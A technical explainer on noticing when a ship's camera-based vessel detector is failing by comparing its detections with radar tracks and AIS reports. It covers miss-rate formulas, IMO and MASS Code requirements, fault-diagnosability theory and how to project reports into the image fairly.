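# Detecting a failing ship camera detector by comparing it with radar and AIS

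## The camera detector, its two reference channels and the duty to notice failure

A camera detector is a trained neural network that finds and classifies vessels and other objects in images from a ship's cameras. On an autonomous ship, or one with a small crew and an operator ashore, it does part of the work of the human lookout. The collision-avoidance software, or the operator, relies on its list of vessels when deciding whether to give way. The network can get worse without producing an error message. If salt on a lens causes it to miss two vessels, it still processes the image and produces a list, and nothing in the list shows that vessels are missing.

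Besides cameras, ships can use radar and the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio system in which ships broadcast their own positions, to find other vessels. Neither depends on light passing through a lens. Software can therefore count how often the camera detector misses a vessel that radar or AIS reports, and raise an alarm when the count rises above its usual level.

### What each channel reports

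The camera detector works on single images, usually several a second. For each image it returns a set of boxes, each with a class label (cargo ship, sailing boat, buoy) and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The horizontal position of the box gives the object's bearing if the software knows which way the camera points. Bearings are very fine, since one pixel covers about 0.03° in an image 1,920 pixels wide that spans 60° of the horizon. Range is much less precise, because with a single camera the software has to infer it from the object's apparent size or from how far the waterline lies below the horizon. Small craft also cover few pixels at a distance. In the same image, a 10-metre boat seen side-on at two nautical miles is five pixels long.

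Radar sends out radio pulses from a turning antenna and measures the delay and direction of the echoes. A ship's antenna typically turns once every two or three seconds, so each object is scanned at that interval. Tracking software joins successive echoes into a radar track, which represents one moving object with a course and a speed. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, sets minimum performance standards. IMO's *Adoption of the revised performance standards for radar equipment*, which covers sets installed since July 2008, specifies bearings accurate to within 1° and ranges accurate to within 30 metres or 1% of the range scale in use, whichever is greater. Its detection ranges assume an echo in at least 8 of 10 scans, so a compliant radar may miss an object at those ranges on one turn in five. The tracker has one minute to show the trend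 of a new object's motion and three minutes to predict that motion. A radar track therefore summarises the last few minutes, while a camera image covers a fraction of a second.

An echo carries little information about what the object is. Its strength depends on the object's size, shape and material, and small objects return weak echoes. IMO expects X-band radar (around 9 GHz) to detect a typical channel marker one metre high at two nautical miles, and S-band radar (around 3 GHz) to detect it at only one. But the longer S-band waves are less affected by rain and by echoes from the sea surface. Radar can also merge neighbouring objects, so two fishing boats side by side can produce one radar echo but two camera boxes. The IMO standard requires radar to separate two objects at equal range only if they are 2.5° apart, which is about 80 metres at one nautical mile.

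An AIS receiver lists the identity, position, course and speed that other vessels broadcast about themselves. A large ship transmits every 2 to 10 seconds under way, depending on its speed and whether it is turning, and every three minutes at anchor. The simpler sets on small craft usually transmit every 30 seconds under way. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the position accuracy as roughly 10 metres, depending on satellite navigation, and rates the range as long. AIS cannot report drifting containers, vessels without a transmitter or ships whose crews have switched the set off. The SOLAS convention, the main treaty on ship safety, obliges ships fitted with AIS to keep it running, though the wording that IMO adopted in 2026 contains an exception for the protection of navigational information.

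### How a camera detector fails in service

Bad weather and bad light are the best-described causes. Liu and colleagues list rain, snow, haze, low light and glare as the things that interfere with a visible-light camera, and the imaging models they collect make it possible to say how much is lost. For haze the model is

g = f·t + A·(1 − t)

where f is the brightness a pixel would have in clear air, g the brightness the camera records, A the brightness of the haze itself, and t the share of light that gets through, between 0 and 1. Take one pixel on a hull and one on the sea just beside it. Both lie at the same distance, so t and A are the same for both, and subtracting one equation from the other leaves

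g(hull) − g(sea) = t·(f(hull) − f(sea)).

The haze multiplies the contrast by t. In uniform haze, t falls exponentially with distance. If half the light gets through one nautical mile, a quarter gets through two and a sixteenth through four. A detector in thickening fog therefore loses distant vessels first and may still detect near ones well.

Darkness works in a similar way. The low-light model multiplies the whole scene by an illumination factor below 1, which reduces every contrast but not the sensor's electronic noise. Rain adds bright streaks to the image. Snow is worse per pixel because the flakes completely cover parts of the scene.

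Other failures begin in the equipment, in the software or in the traffic, and they look quite different from one another.

| Cause | What changes | How it usually begins | What the detector gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty or blocked lens | A film or patch hides the same part of every image | Over hours with salt spray, at once with ice or a bird dropping | Misses vessels on the bearings behind the patch |
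| Glare | Pixels near the sun or its reflection reach their maximum value | Within minutes, as the ship turns or the sun sinks | Misses vessels near the sun's bearing |
| Darkness | Contrast sinks towards the sensor noise | At dusk, predictably | Misses unlit and small craft first |
| Fog | Contrast falls with distance | Over minutes or hours | Misses distant vessels first |
| Shifted mount | The image stays sharp, but the camera points elsewhere | At once after a knock, slowly through vibration | Finds vessels and gives them all the same bearing error |
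| Unfamiliar vessel type | The image stays sharp, but the training images held nothing similar | On entry into new waters or a new trade | Misses or mislabels one kind of vessel |
| Faulty software update | New network weights, or a change in how software prepares the image | At a known moment, often on every camera | Anything, from a slight loss to total blindness |

The last three rows matter for design because these causes do not degrade the image. A simple image-quality monitor, which measures blur and brightness, has a fair chance of detecting the first four causes but will miss these three. For example, if the mount has turned by 1°, the image is still sharp, but a vessel two nautical miles away appears about 65 metres to one side of its true position.

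### Why the confidence score is weak evidence

The average confidence score leaves out the vessels that the network misses, which limits its use for detecting failure even though the network already produces the scores. A missed vessel has either no box, and so no score, or a box whose score is so low that the software discards it.

Suppose ten vessels are in view, six near with confidence scores of 0.9 and four distant with scores of 0.6, and the software drops every box that scores below 0.5. The mean score is 0.78. Haze then lowers the near vessels' scores to 0.85 and the distant vessels' scores below 0.5. The detector now misses four of the ten vessels, but its mean score rises to 0.85 because only the near vessels are still counted.

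A low cut-off would reduce this effect but leave a deeper problem. Training adjusts the scores on a fixed set of labelled images and does not ensure that they are reliable on different ones, so a network can give a wrong answer a high score when the input is unfamiliar. The score is also not an independent check on the detection, because both are computed from the same pixels with the same weights. If an opaque patch covers part of the lens, the network detects no vessels there and produces no low score, just as it would for empty water. The shifted mount does not change the scores at all.

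If the scores drop for vessels that radar and AIS both confirm, that is still a reasonable early hint of haze or dirt. But the hint depends on radar and AIS to establish which vessels are there.

### The duty in the MASS Code

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) addresses whether a system should detect its own limits. The Code is the annex to resolution MSC.595(111), which IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted in May 2026. Two of its definitions are relevant to this question.

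The Operational Design Domain (ODD) is "the design range in which a system can operate as intended". It applies to one system, here the camera detector, and might state the visibility, light and sea conditions for which the maker designed it. The Operational Envelope (OE) applies to the whole ship and describes its capabilities and limitations under autonomous or remote operation, including the waters, the traffic and the division of work between people and machines. At night, a camera detector may be outside its ODD while the ship, with radar and an attentive remote operator, is still within its OE. Under the Code, this is a degraded state; a ship is in a fallback state only when it cannot stay within its OE.

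Under paragraph 8.3.2.2, an autonomous or remotely operated system should stay inside its ODD and be capable of detecting "whether its current state of operation meets the ODD". IMO's definition of the ODD includes both external factors, such as the environment, and internal events, such as the failure or degradation of a component. On that reading, the duty covers salt on the camera lens as well as fog. A visibility meter on the mast would detect only the fog.

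The Code's chapters on operational context, system design and software do not prescribe a method, in keeping with its stated goal-based and technology-neutral principles. A designer may meet the paragraph by comparing the camera detector with radar and AIS or by another method, but has to convince the flag state's administration that the choice works. A related provision on software calls for crew and remote operators to have the means to verify the accuracy of a system's output at any time during operations. A running count of disagreements could also serve this purpose.

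None of this is binding yet. The resolution invites governments to give effect to the Code from 1 July 2026, and these provisions use "should" throughout. The Code covers cargo ships and applies function by function, so it includes a crewed ship with one autonomous function. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the organisation expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032. DNV, a classification society that writes technical rules for ships and checks that ships meet them, gives 2032 as the earliest date in its summary *IMO MSC 111* (2026). It adds that the committee recognised that the timeline may need to be reviewed.

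### Checking one sensor against another

Testing one instrument against another is much older than the Code. When a navigator takes compass bearings of three landmarks and draws them on the chart, the lines seldom meet at a point. They form a small triangle, the "cocked hat", and a large one is a sign that something is wrong. *Navigational data risk*, published by the Nautical Institute, the professional body for mariners, still advises frequent cross-checks between different positioning sources. It also warns that with only three sightings the true position probably lies outside the triangle. The triangle shows how far the bearings disagree, but not which of them is wrong.

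Bridge software has since taken over some of this work. An integrated navigation system combines the data from the ship's sensors and presents them together, and IMO's *Adoption of the Revised Performance Standards for Integrated Navigation Systems (INS)* (2007) treats integrity monitoring as an intrinsic function of such a system. Integrity here includes alerting the user, within a specified time, when the system calls for caution or is unfit for use. The rules themselves are short:

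- The system should verify information by comparing data from at least two independent sensors or sources, if available.
- It should give a warning if the verification fails, and also if verification is not possible.
- It should not use data for automatic control if the data failed the check or if no check was possible.

IMO's *Amendments to the Revised Performance Standards for Integrated Navigation Systems (INS)* (2018) dealt mainly with navigational and weather warnings and did not change these rules.

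*Navigation Sensors*, a chapter in a manual for bridge equipment, describes a display that marks each sensor as passed, doubtful or failed. On a ship with a single gyrocompass, the heading is marked "doubtful" while the ship is stopped, because a stationary ship has no course over ground to compare it with. The mark changes to "passed" when the ship begins to move, because there is now evidence to check the heading against, even though the gyrocompass itself has not changed. A check on a camera detector has the same problem on an empty sea, where there are no radar or AIS contacts to compare the detector with.

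These rules need further work before they can apply to cameras. The 2007 standard requires back-ups for position, heading, speed, radar and the chart database, but not for cameras. Its comparisons are also simplest between two readings of one quantity, such as two headings, whereas a camera detector produces a list of objects, and the failure of interest is an object missing from that list. The existing rules are less strict for lists of objects. Under the 2007 standard, software should associate radar and AIS targets, partly for "mutual monitoring". But under the radar standard, when the radar and AIS data for one vessel differ too much, the display should split them into two targets, and IMO adds that "no alarm should be raised".

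Another part of the radar standard is a closer precedent. It calls for a means to determine, while the radar is in use, whether performance has dropped significantly relative to a calibrated standard established at installation. The camera check also needs to compare the sensor with its own past performance when it was healthy.

### The check in outline

The software compares the camera detector with a reference channel, which is radar, AIS or both. Each object reported by the reference channel counts as an eligible encounter if a healthy camera detector should be able to see it, meaning that it is inside the field of view, near enough and large enough, and visibility is adequate. For each eligible encounter, the software looks for a camera detection that matches in direction and time. The unmatched rate is the share of eligible encounters without a match. The software compares this rate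 with the baseline rate, which is the same detector's unmatched rate when it is healthy and in similar conditions. If the baseline is 4 in 100 and 15 of the latest 100 eligible encounters have no match, the software raises an alarm. The ship then treats the camera detector as suspect. It alerts the crew or the remote operator, gives more weight to radar and AIS, and slows down or enters a fallback state if it cannot continue safely without the camera.

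## What a rise in disagreement shows, and which channel is at fault

When radar is the reference channel, the unmatched rate can rise either because the camera detector is missing more real vessels or because the radar is reporting more objects that do not exist.

### One rate, two explanations

Let f be the share of eligible encounters that are false tracks, where the tracking software has joined stray echoes, for example from waves, into an object that is not there. Let p be the camera's detection probability for the real vessels. Out of N encounters, (1 − f)N are real, and the camera detector misses a share 1 − p of them. The other fN are false. The camera sees only empty water there, so all of them go unmatched. Adding the two groups and dividing by N gives the unmatched rate:

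u = (1 − f)(1 − p) + f

Suppose that 3% of radar tracks are false and that a healthy detector finds 95% of real vessels. The baseline share of radar tracks without a camera match, u, is then 0.97 × 0.05 + 0.03, or about 8%. If salt on the lens lowers the detection rate, p, to 0.70, u rises to 0.97 × 0.30 + 0.03, or about 32%. If instead the lens stays clean but rougher seas make 28% of the radar tracks false, u rises to 0.72 × 0.05 + 0.28, also about 32%.

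Multiplying out the formula shows why the two cases look alike:

u = 1 − p(1 − f)

The rate depends only on the product p(1 − f), which is 0.92 in the healthy case and about 0.68 in both of the others. Counting more encounters gives a more precise estimate of the product but does not separate p from f. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025), a theoretical work on diagnosis from noisy measurements, states generally that the true fault cannot be reliably identified if another fault would produce indistinguishable measurements.

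An operator who has only the 32% figure must judge the cause by how common each failure is. If bursts of false radar tracks are nine times as common on a route as camera failures of this size, the radar will cause about nine in ten such alarms.

A two-channel comparison can be useful without identifying the faulty channel. Balakrishnan, Bernard and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems with Multiple Sensor Modalities*, simulated a factory floor where cameras and radio tags both located the workers. Their monitor required the two positions to agree within 5 centimetres throughout the previous half second. If the positions did not agree, the controller ignored both and assumed that the worker had been moving at top speed since the last consistent position. This rule is sensible when the safe response is to stop a robot arm. Identifying the failed channel matters much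 more on a ship, because a ship that ignored both its camera and its radar would have only AIS left for finding other vessels.

### What AIS adds

Waves do not transmit AIS reports, so a false radar track caused by waves matches an AIS report only if one happens to fall within the association gate. The gate is the largest difference at which the software still treats two reports as the same object.

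Suppose that half of the real vessels carry AIS and that one false track in 100 matches an AIS report by accident. If f is 0.28, then 1,000 radar tracks consist of 720 real vessels, 360 of them with AIS, and 280 false tracks, about three of which match an AIS report. Fewer than 1% of the tracks confirmed by AIS are then false, compared with 28% of all tracks, so for confirmed tracks the formula reduces to roughly u = 1 − p.

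| State of the channels | f | p | Unmatched rate, all radar tracks | Unmatched rate, tracks confirmed by AIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.03 | 0.95 | 8% | 5% |
| Camera detector degraded | 0.03 | 0.70 | 32% | 30% |
| Many false radar tracks | 0.28 | 0.95 | 32% | 6% |
| Both at once | 0.28 | 0.70 | 50% | 31% |

The rate for confirmed tracks changes with the camera detector's performance and barely changes with the radar's, even when both are degraded. Using only confirmed tracks reduces the sample, here to half of the real vessels, and excludes small craft without AIS.

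The two rates together also give an estimate of f. With p taken from the confirmed tracks, the rearranged formula is f = 1 − (1 − u)/p. If u is 0.32, f is 0.28 when p is 0.95 and 0.03 when p is 0.70. This works only if the camera detector finds vessels without AIS as easily as those with it. Usually it does not, because vessels without AIS are smaller. If it finds 95% of the AIS vessels but only 80% of the others, the estimate is 11% when the true figure is 3%. A sudden change in the estimate is therefore better evidence than its level.

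### Three comparisons and their patterns

Software can also compare each pair of channels and check which comparisons have moved away from their usual levels. The table applies when each rise in disagreement is too large to be due to chance.

| Radar tracks without a camera detection | AIS reports without a camera detection | Mismatches between radar and AIS | Likely culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Normal | Camera detector or its mount |
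| Up | Normal | Up | Radar, through false tracks or a bearing error |
| Normal | Up | Up | AIS, or the ship's own position or heading |
| Normal | Normal | Up | Radar or AIS, one of which is missing vessels |
| Up | Normal | Normal | Camera detector, for vessels without AIS, or a moderate number of false radar tracks |
| Up | Up | Up | More than one channel |

The ship's own heading appears in the table because the camera and radar both measure direction from the bow, whereas an AIS report gives latitude and longitude. The software needs the ship's own position and heading to find an AIS vessel in the image. If the gyrocompass is off by 3°, every AIS vessel appears 3° from where the camera and radar find it, so AIS looks faulty even though every report is correct.

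Radar and AIS often disagree even when both are working, since many small craft carry no AIS. If half of real vessels carry AIS and 3% of radar tracks are false, about 52% of radar tracks have no matching AIS report. If false tracks rise to 28%, that figure rises only to 64%, a much smaller relative change than the jump from 8% to 32% in the camera comparison. Counting the two kinds of mismatch separately also helps. AIS reports without a radar track suggest that the radar is missing vessels, while radar tracks without an AIS report suggest false tracks or ships that are not transmitting.

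The whole table depends on the channels erring independently, meaning that an error in one does not make a matching error in another more likely. If radar and AIS placed a vessel in the same wrong position, the camera would be outvoted even though it was right. This can happen if the check reads targets that the bridge display has already merged from radar and AIS, because an AIS error can then enter both reference channels. The check should therefore use radar tracks from before the merge.

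Weather can break the assumption too, because heavy rain may lower p and raise f at the same time. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) call interacting faults, such as a misaligned sensor in fog, "synergistic". They warn that the combined symptoms can resemble ordinary variation in the scene and escape standard diagnostic thresholds. They obtained their examples by combining single faults from their own catalogue of road-vehicle sensors, so the examples show what is possible but not how often it happens. A failure that affects all three channels alike may leave every comparison normal.

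### Camera detections without a reference track

The opposite mismatch, in which the camera detector reports a vessel and the reference channel does not, also has two explanations. Either the detection is false, perhaps a wave crest or a reflection, or the reference channel has missed a real object. If q is the share of camera detections that are false and r is the reference channel's detection probability for the real objects the camera finds, the share of detections without a track is

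v = 1 − r(1 − q)

The formula for v has the same form as the formula for u, but v is normally higher and less steady. Kayaks and small fibreglass boats return weak radar echoes and seldom carry AIS, so r depends heavily on the local traffic. If q is 2% and r is 0.80 on an offshore route, v is 22%. Near a marina, where r might be 0.60, v is 41%, although the camera detector has not changed.

A more basic reason to give v less weight is that, like the average confidence score, it leaves out the vessels that the camera detector misses. A completely blind camera detector has no unmatched detections. In haze, v may even fall, because the vessels the camera still detects are near ones, which the radar tracks well.

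The measure of unmatched camera detections, v, is still worth recording. A faulty software update that makes the network report wave crests as boats would raise v but leave u, the measure of unmatched radar and AIS tracks, at its baseline. A shifted camera mount raises both, because each vessel then counts once as an unmatched track and once as an unmatched detection a few degrees away, always to the same side. Haze or false radar tracks would not produce such a regular offset.

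### How many faults the comparisons can identify

The rule that two channels are too few and three may suffice has a formal counterpart. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2021), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, took a theory that engineers had developed in the 1960s and 1970s for computers with many processors and applied it to self-driving cars. In this theory, modules test one another, and each test returns pass or fail. A set of tests is κ-diagnosable if its results always identify every faulty module, provided that no more than κ modules are faulty. For n modules this holds exactly when three conditions are met:

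- κ is at most (n − 1)/2.
- At least κ other modules test each module.
- For every whole number m from 0 to κ − 1, every group of n − 2κ + m modules tests more than m modules outside the group.

With two channels, the first condition limits κ to one half, so κ, a whole number, must be zero. No test between a camera and a radar can therefore guarantee to identify even a single fault. Three channels allow κ = 1, and the other two conditions hold if the camera tests the radar, the radar tests AIS and AIS tests the camera. A ship would need at least five channels to be sure of identifying two simultaneous faults.

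The theorem assumes that a test by a healthy module is always right. That is false for a single vessel at sea, because a healthy camera detector misses one in 20 and a healthy radar produces some false tracks. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) shows the effect of relaxing this assumption for a car's obstacle detection, using 16 possible failures and 18 tests that compare the outputs of the camera, radar, laser scanner and fusion software, which merges the three lists of obstacles. If a test fails whenever either output is wrong, the tests can identify up to five simultaneous failures. The number drops to three if a test may also pass when both outputs are wrong, and to zero if it may pass when only one is wrong. A rate over many encounters is closer to a reliable test than any single comparison, which is a good reason to apply the three-channel table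 to rates rather than to individual vessels.

The 2021 experiment simulated a car running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a scene that was modelled on a 2020 accident in Taiwan. The 40 runs covered clear weather, rain, night and traffic, and an overturned truck blocked the car's lane in half of them. Apollo failed to detect the truck in 70% of the runs where it was present, and the car hit it 14 times. Antonante and colleagues compared the channels' lists of obstacles and counted a mismatch in the car's own lane as critical. The share of critical alarms that were correct ranged from 92% in rain to 100% in clear weather without traffic, and the alarms came about four seconds before impact on average.

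They concluded that the monitor would have prevented nearly all of the accidents. The percentages support this less strongly than they seem to. In each variant, the correct and false critical alarms add up to 100%, so the figures appear to be shares of the alarms raised and don't show how many failures raised no alarm. Most of the false critical alarms came in rain, when the camera network mistook patches of wet road for obstacles. The other channels did not share these detections, and this kind of mismatch is also the weaker evidence at sea.

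In a further test in the same work, the car received false satellite positions for a few tenths of a second. The monitor detected the fault every time, but it identified the faulty modules in only 46% of cases when it compared two successive moments, and in none when it used a single moment. The false position had also corrupted the fused position estimate, so two modules were faulty and the system could identify only one. A ship has the same weakness wherever one channel feeds another. For example, the software uses the ship's own satellite position to place AIS vessels in the camera image.

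In 2022 Antonante and colleagues used ten simulated road scenes to test several methods of identifying which sensor was at fault. The best, a probabilistic model trained on labelled failures, reached 93.3% accuracy. A crude rule that ranked the sensors by reliability, with the camera last, and always attributed the fault to the lower-ranked one reached 92.4%, but it raised more false alarms. Despite its accuracy, the probabilistic model found only 67% of the faults present, and 85% of the faults it reported were real.

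The ranking changed when the task was only to detect that something was wrong. Raising an alarm whenever any test failed was 89% accurate, against 77% for the probabilistic model, which sometimes classified a failed test as a false alarm. This suggests that a ship could use a simple unmatched rate to raise the alarm, then use the three-way comparison to look for the faulty channel. The 2022 tests' method for finding missed obstacles is not worth copying, because it compared only the number of objects in each list. A camera that missed one boat and reported one that wasn't there would pass.

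Both works are several years old and concern simulated road traffic, so their percentages are weak evidence about a modern detector at sea. The limit on κ still applies because it is mathematical.

*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent method that tries to identify faults without extra sensors. It predicts how a robot's self-tests should turn out under each suspected fault, for instance how many distinct points the software should find in an image. It then compares these predictions with the actual results and chooses the movement that would make the suspected faults easiest to tell apart. The paper's example is a space robot that changes its orientation while navigating by camera. The method assumes only one fault at a time, so it does not solve the problem of simultaneous failures.

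Moving the camera to diagnose a fault could also work on ships. If a radar track has no matching camera detection and the camera can pan, turning the camera by 10° moves that bearing to another part of the lens. A vessel hidden behind a patch of salt would then reappear, but if the radar track were false, the camera would still show empty water. This test doesn't need AIS, so it would also work for small craft that don't carry it.

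### Degraded, outside the ODD, or both

If the comparisons point clearly to the camera detector, they show that it finds fewer vessels than it used to, which is evidence of degradation. They do not show whether it has left its operational design domain (ODD), the written range of conditions it is designed for, because the unmatched rate measures performance rather than conditions.

A detector can degrade while the weather, light and sea state are all within the stated range. On a clear day with ten miles of visibility, a faulty software update might lower p from 0.95 to 0.70. IMO's definition of the ODD complicates this case because it also covers internal events. A dirty lens or an unapproved software version takes the ship outside its ODD only if the maker listed a clean lens or an approved version as a condition. Two ships with the same fault and the same unmatched rate could therefore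 differ under the MASS Code on whether they have left their ODD.

The detector can also be outside its ODD without a rise in the unmatched rate. Say the ODD requires two miles of visibility, and fog reduces it to one and a half. If all the traffic is within half a mile, the detector may still find 95% of it, and the unmatched rate stays at its baseline. That result covers only the vessels that were present and doesn't show whether the detector would find one a mile and a half away. Since eligible encounters require adequate visibility, the check may also have no encounters to count, in which case the rate is missing rather than low.

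Road-vehicle standards make a similar distinction. Possenti and colleagues assign hardware, calibration and software faults to ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctioning electronics, and environmental interference to ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as built but are not good enough for the situation. This distinction only partly matches the ODD boundary, since fog within the stated limits is inside the ODD but may still cause the detector to miss some objects.

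The experiments on road vehicles do not show that comparing channels can identify a departure from the ODD. Antonante and colleagues (2022) included a failure called "out-of-distribution sample", meaning an input unlike the network's training images, which is close to the idea of leaving the ODD. But they labelled a camera or laser network as having this failure exactly when its list of obstacles was wrong. The labels therefore record whether the network made an error, regardless of how familiar the input was.

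To meet the Code's paragraph on the ODD, a ship needs to measure the listed conditions directly, such as visibility, light and sea state, as well as the unmatched rate. If the rate rises while every measured condition is within its limits, the likely causes are a fault in the equipment or software, or a condition the maker did not list, such as an unfamiliar type of vessel. If a condition has crossed its limit, the detector is outside its ODD whatever the rate is.

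## Building a fair comparison between the channels

The unmatched rate depends on the comparison procedure as well as on the camera detector. If the software searches the wrong part of the image for a vessel, or counts a boat hidden behind a headland as one that should be visible, it records a miss that the detector did not cause. For each image, the software has to adjust the radar and AIS data to the moment of exposure, calculate where every reported object should appear, determine whether a healthy detector would find it, look for a matching box and record the result.

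### Bringing the reports to the time of the image

The latest AIS report or radar echo may be several seconds old when the camera captures an image. Radar and AIS supply a course and speed, which software can use to move a position forwards or backwards to the time of the image. A single camera box has neither, so the image is the natural time reference. *NavEYE* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shipboard system that matches camera, radar and AIS data by aligning everything to the video frame once a second.

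All the clocks must agree, and each image's timestamp must record when it was exposed rather than when it reached the computer. *Image and AIS Data Fusion Technique for Maritime Computer Vision Applications* (Gülsoylu, Koch and colleagues, 2023) used images from public webcams in Hamburg, where network delays gave some images late timestamps. As a result, the software predicted positions well ahead of the vessels in the picture.

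The simplest prediction is dead reckoning, which multiplies the reported speed by the age of the report and moves the vessel that far along its course. According to Gülsoylu and colleagues, Yongqiang Lu's group matched 69.35% of vessels in the English Channel without this correction and 75.70% with it. Dead reckoning goes wrong when a vessel turns. For a vessel moving at 12 knots and turning 30° a minute, the error is about 3 metres after 10 seconds and 24 metres after 30 seconds, the usual reporting interval for small craft.

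Interpolating between the reports before and after the image reduces this error, but the software has to wait for the later report. Gülsoylu and colleagues used reports from up to 30 seconds on either side of the image. That wait is too long for collision avoidance but not for a check that counts misses over hours, so the check should store the camera's boxes and interpolate where possible.

### From a position to a place in the image

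The software calculates the compass bearing from the ship to the predicted position, then subtracts the ship's heading and the camera's mounting angle. This leaves an angle α from the centre of the image. For an image W pixels wide with a horizontal field of view F, the horizontal pixel position is

u = W/2 + f·tan α, where f = W / (2·tan(F/2))

The NavEYE camera is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 62.82°, so its focal length f is about 1,572 pixels. A vessel 17° to the right of the camera's axis appears 480 pixels from the centre. Assigning the same number of pixels to every degree would place it 40 pixels further out, an error of about 1.3°.

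The calculation needs the ship's heading (the direction of the bow), not its course over ground, because a ship making 10 knots through a one-knot cross-current moves almost 6° away from its heading. The distance between the ship's satellite antenna and the camera also matters. If they are 40 metres apart along the hull, the bearing of a vessel one nautical mile off the beam shifts by 1.2°.

Charted landmarks can be used to check the ship's heading. *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection* (2022) shows how errors in a ship's own position and heading misalign the radar picture with the chart and lead to false matches. It estimates the heading from the radar ranges and bearings of two known landmarks. If a lighthouse appears in the right place on the radar but in the wrong place in the camera image, the problem is more likely to be the camera's mounting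 angle than the heading.

### A worked example at one nautical mile

Take a 250-metre ship crossing ahead at 12 knots, one nautical mile (1,852 metres) away. It moves 6.2 metres a second. If its AIS report is 5 seconds old and the software does not correct for this, the reported position is 31 metres behind the true one. The bearing error is

arctan(31 / 1,852) ≈ 1.0°

The AIS position also refers to the ship's antenna rather than to the middle of its hull. If the antenna is 25 metres from the stern, it is 100 metres aft of the hull's centre, which is where the centre of the camera box should be. The resulting error is

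arctan(100 / 1,852) ≈ 3.1°

Both errors point towards the stern, so the software looks about 4°, or 110 pixels, away from the centre of the box. If the antenna were near the bow, the errors would partly cancel. If the ship were heading straight for the camera, neither error would change the bearing much.

AIS supplies the data for both corrections, since ships also broadcast the distances from the antenna to the bow, stern and sides. *Fusing Monocular RGB Images with AIS Data* (Holst, Gülsoylu and Frintrop, 2025) used these distances and the reported heading to draw the hull's outline on the water, moved it forward by dead reckoning and projected it into the image. The outline also gives the expected width of the box. If a moving vessel broadcasts no heading, its course is a reasonable substitute.

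### Deciding what a healthy camera should see

The software now knows where each object should appear, but many of these objects are not fair tests of the detector.

**Field of view.** The comparison should exclude vessels within a margin of the image edge, because a small bearing error can put a vessel on the wrong side of the edge, and cutting off part of a vessel shifts the centre of its box. A margin of half the vessel's angular width plus the association gate avoids both problems. Ships with several cameras also need to combine partial views of the same vessel. Helgesen, Thyri and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of camera-based maritime collision avoidance for autonomous urban passenger ferries*, did this on a ferry with eight cameras by projecting the boxes onto the sea surface and merging neighbouring ones into one position per target.

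**Range and apparent size.** A fixed maximum range is easy to explain and works for radar tracks without AIS, whose true size is unknown. Zardoua, Sebbar and colleagues (2022), in *Role and Integration of Image Processing Systems in Maritime Target Tracking*, give 5 to 10 kilometres as typical coverage for shore cameras. But range alone treats a tanker and a dinghy alike. Where AIS provides the dimensions, the width in pixels is a better criterion:

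n = f·w / R

Here R is the range and w is the visible width, roughly L·|sin θ| + B·|cos θ| for a ship of length L and beam B whose heading makes an angle θ with the line of sight. Suppose tests show the detector is reliable at widths of 12 pixels or more. With the NavEYE camera, an 8-metre boat seen side-on becomes eligible at about 0.6 nautical miles. A cargo ship 200 metres long and 30 metres wide becomes eligible at 2.1 nautical miles when seen end-on. Side-on, the same ship would become eligible at 14 nautical miles, but its waterline is below the horizon at that distance, so the rule still needs a maximum range.

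A strict size limit keeps the baseline miss rate low and steady, but it excludes the small and distant vessels that haze hides first. Loosening the limit includes these vessels but increases the number that a healthy detector misses. Counting near and distant vessels separately, each with its own baseline, avoids this trade-off.

A chart shows which bearings are blocked by land, and a fixed mask can exclude the parts of the camera's view occluded by the ship's own masts and cranes. Helgesen and colleagues used a map to discard detections on land and at floating docks, because boats moored along the canal would have overwhelmed the tracker. The same map can exclude moored boats from the comparison. *Towards A COLREGs Compliant Autonomous Surface Vessel in a Constrained Channel* (2022) describes a related problem in which vessels near the coastline merge with the land and disappear as separate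 targets.

For other ships, the software can compare angular widths. The 250-metre ship in the example covers 7.7° of the horizon and could hide any small boat behind it. Since AIS does not report a ship's height above the water, the software can't determine whether a taller vessel would show above the nearer one. A cautious rule is to exclude a vessel when a nearer hull covers more than half its width.

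At night a daylight camera may show only a vessel's lights, so a detector trained on hulls should not be expected to find it. Some detectors do use the lights, and one system that Holst and colleagues review had a separate night-time method for this. A thermal camera images heat, so it can work in darkness, but a hull close to the temperature of the water shows little contrast. Each type of camera therefore needs its own eligibility rule and baseline. These should define night by the sun's calculated height rather than by the brightness of the image.

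### The visibility trap

It is fair to exclude vessels that a healthy detector would miss in poor visibility, but a badly designed visibility filter can also hide a detector failure. Suppose that radar detects 100 vessels within range in clear air, and salt on the lens hides 30 of them from the camera. The detector misses those 30 and four of the other 70, so the unmatched rate is 34%. If the filter estimates visibility from the camera image and excludes vessels wherever the contrast is low, it removes the 30 hidden vessels. That leaves four misses among 70, so the unmatched rate falls to about 6%, which is almost normal even though the lens is still dirty.

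Gülsoylu and colleagues encountered this effect while preparing their images. They used their vessel detector and AIS to remove images without ships. Their preprocessing also removed dark scenes, heavy fog and images with raindrops across the whole lens. This did little harm to a collection of ship pictures, but a monitor that filtered its evidence this way would discard the failures it was meant to find.

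Eligibility should therefore be determined without using the image or the detector's output. It can be based on a visibility meter, the clock, the chart and the reference channels. But a meter on the mast measures only the air around the ship and may miss a fog bank two miles ahead, so some missed detections in patchy fog will look like detector failures.

Software that stops counting below a certain visibility leaves a gap in the comparison, even if an independent meter measures the visibility. Grouping vessels by range as a fraction of visibility keeps more of the evidence. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which the contrast of a dark object falls to 5%. In uniform haze, about 47% of the contrast remains at a quarter of that distance and 22% at half. A vessel one mile away in four-mile visibility can therefore share a baseline with one half a mile away in two-mile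 visibility, provided they are about the same size in pixels.

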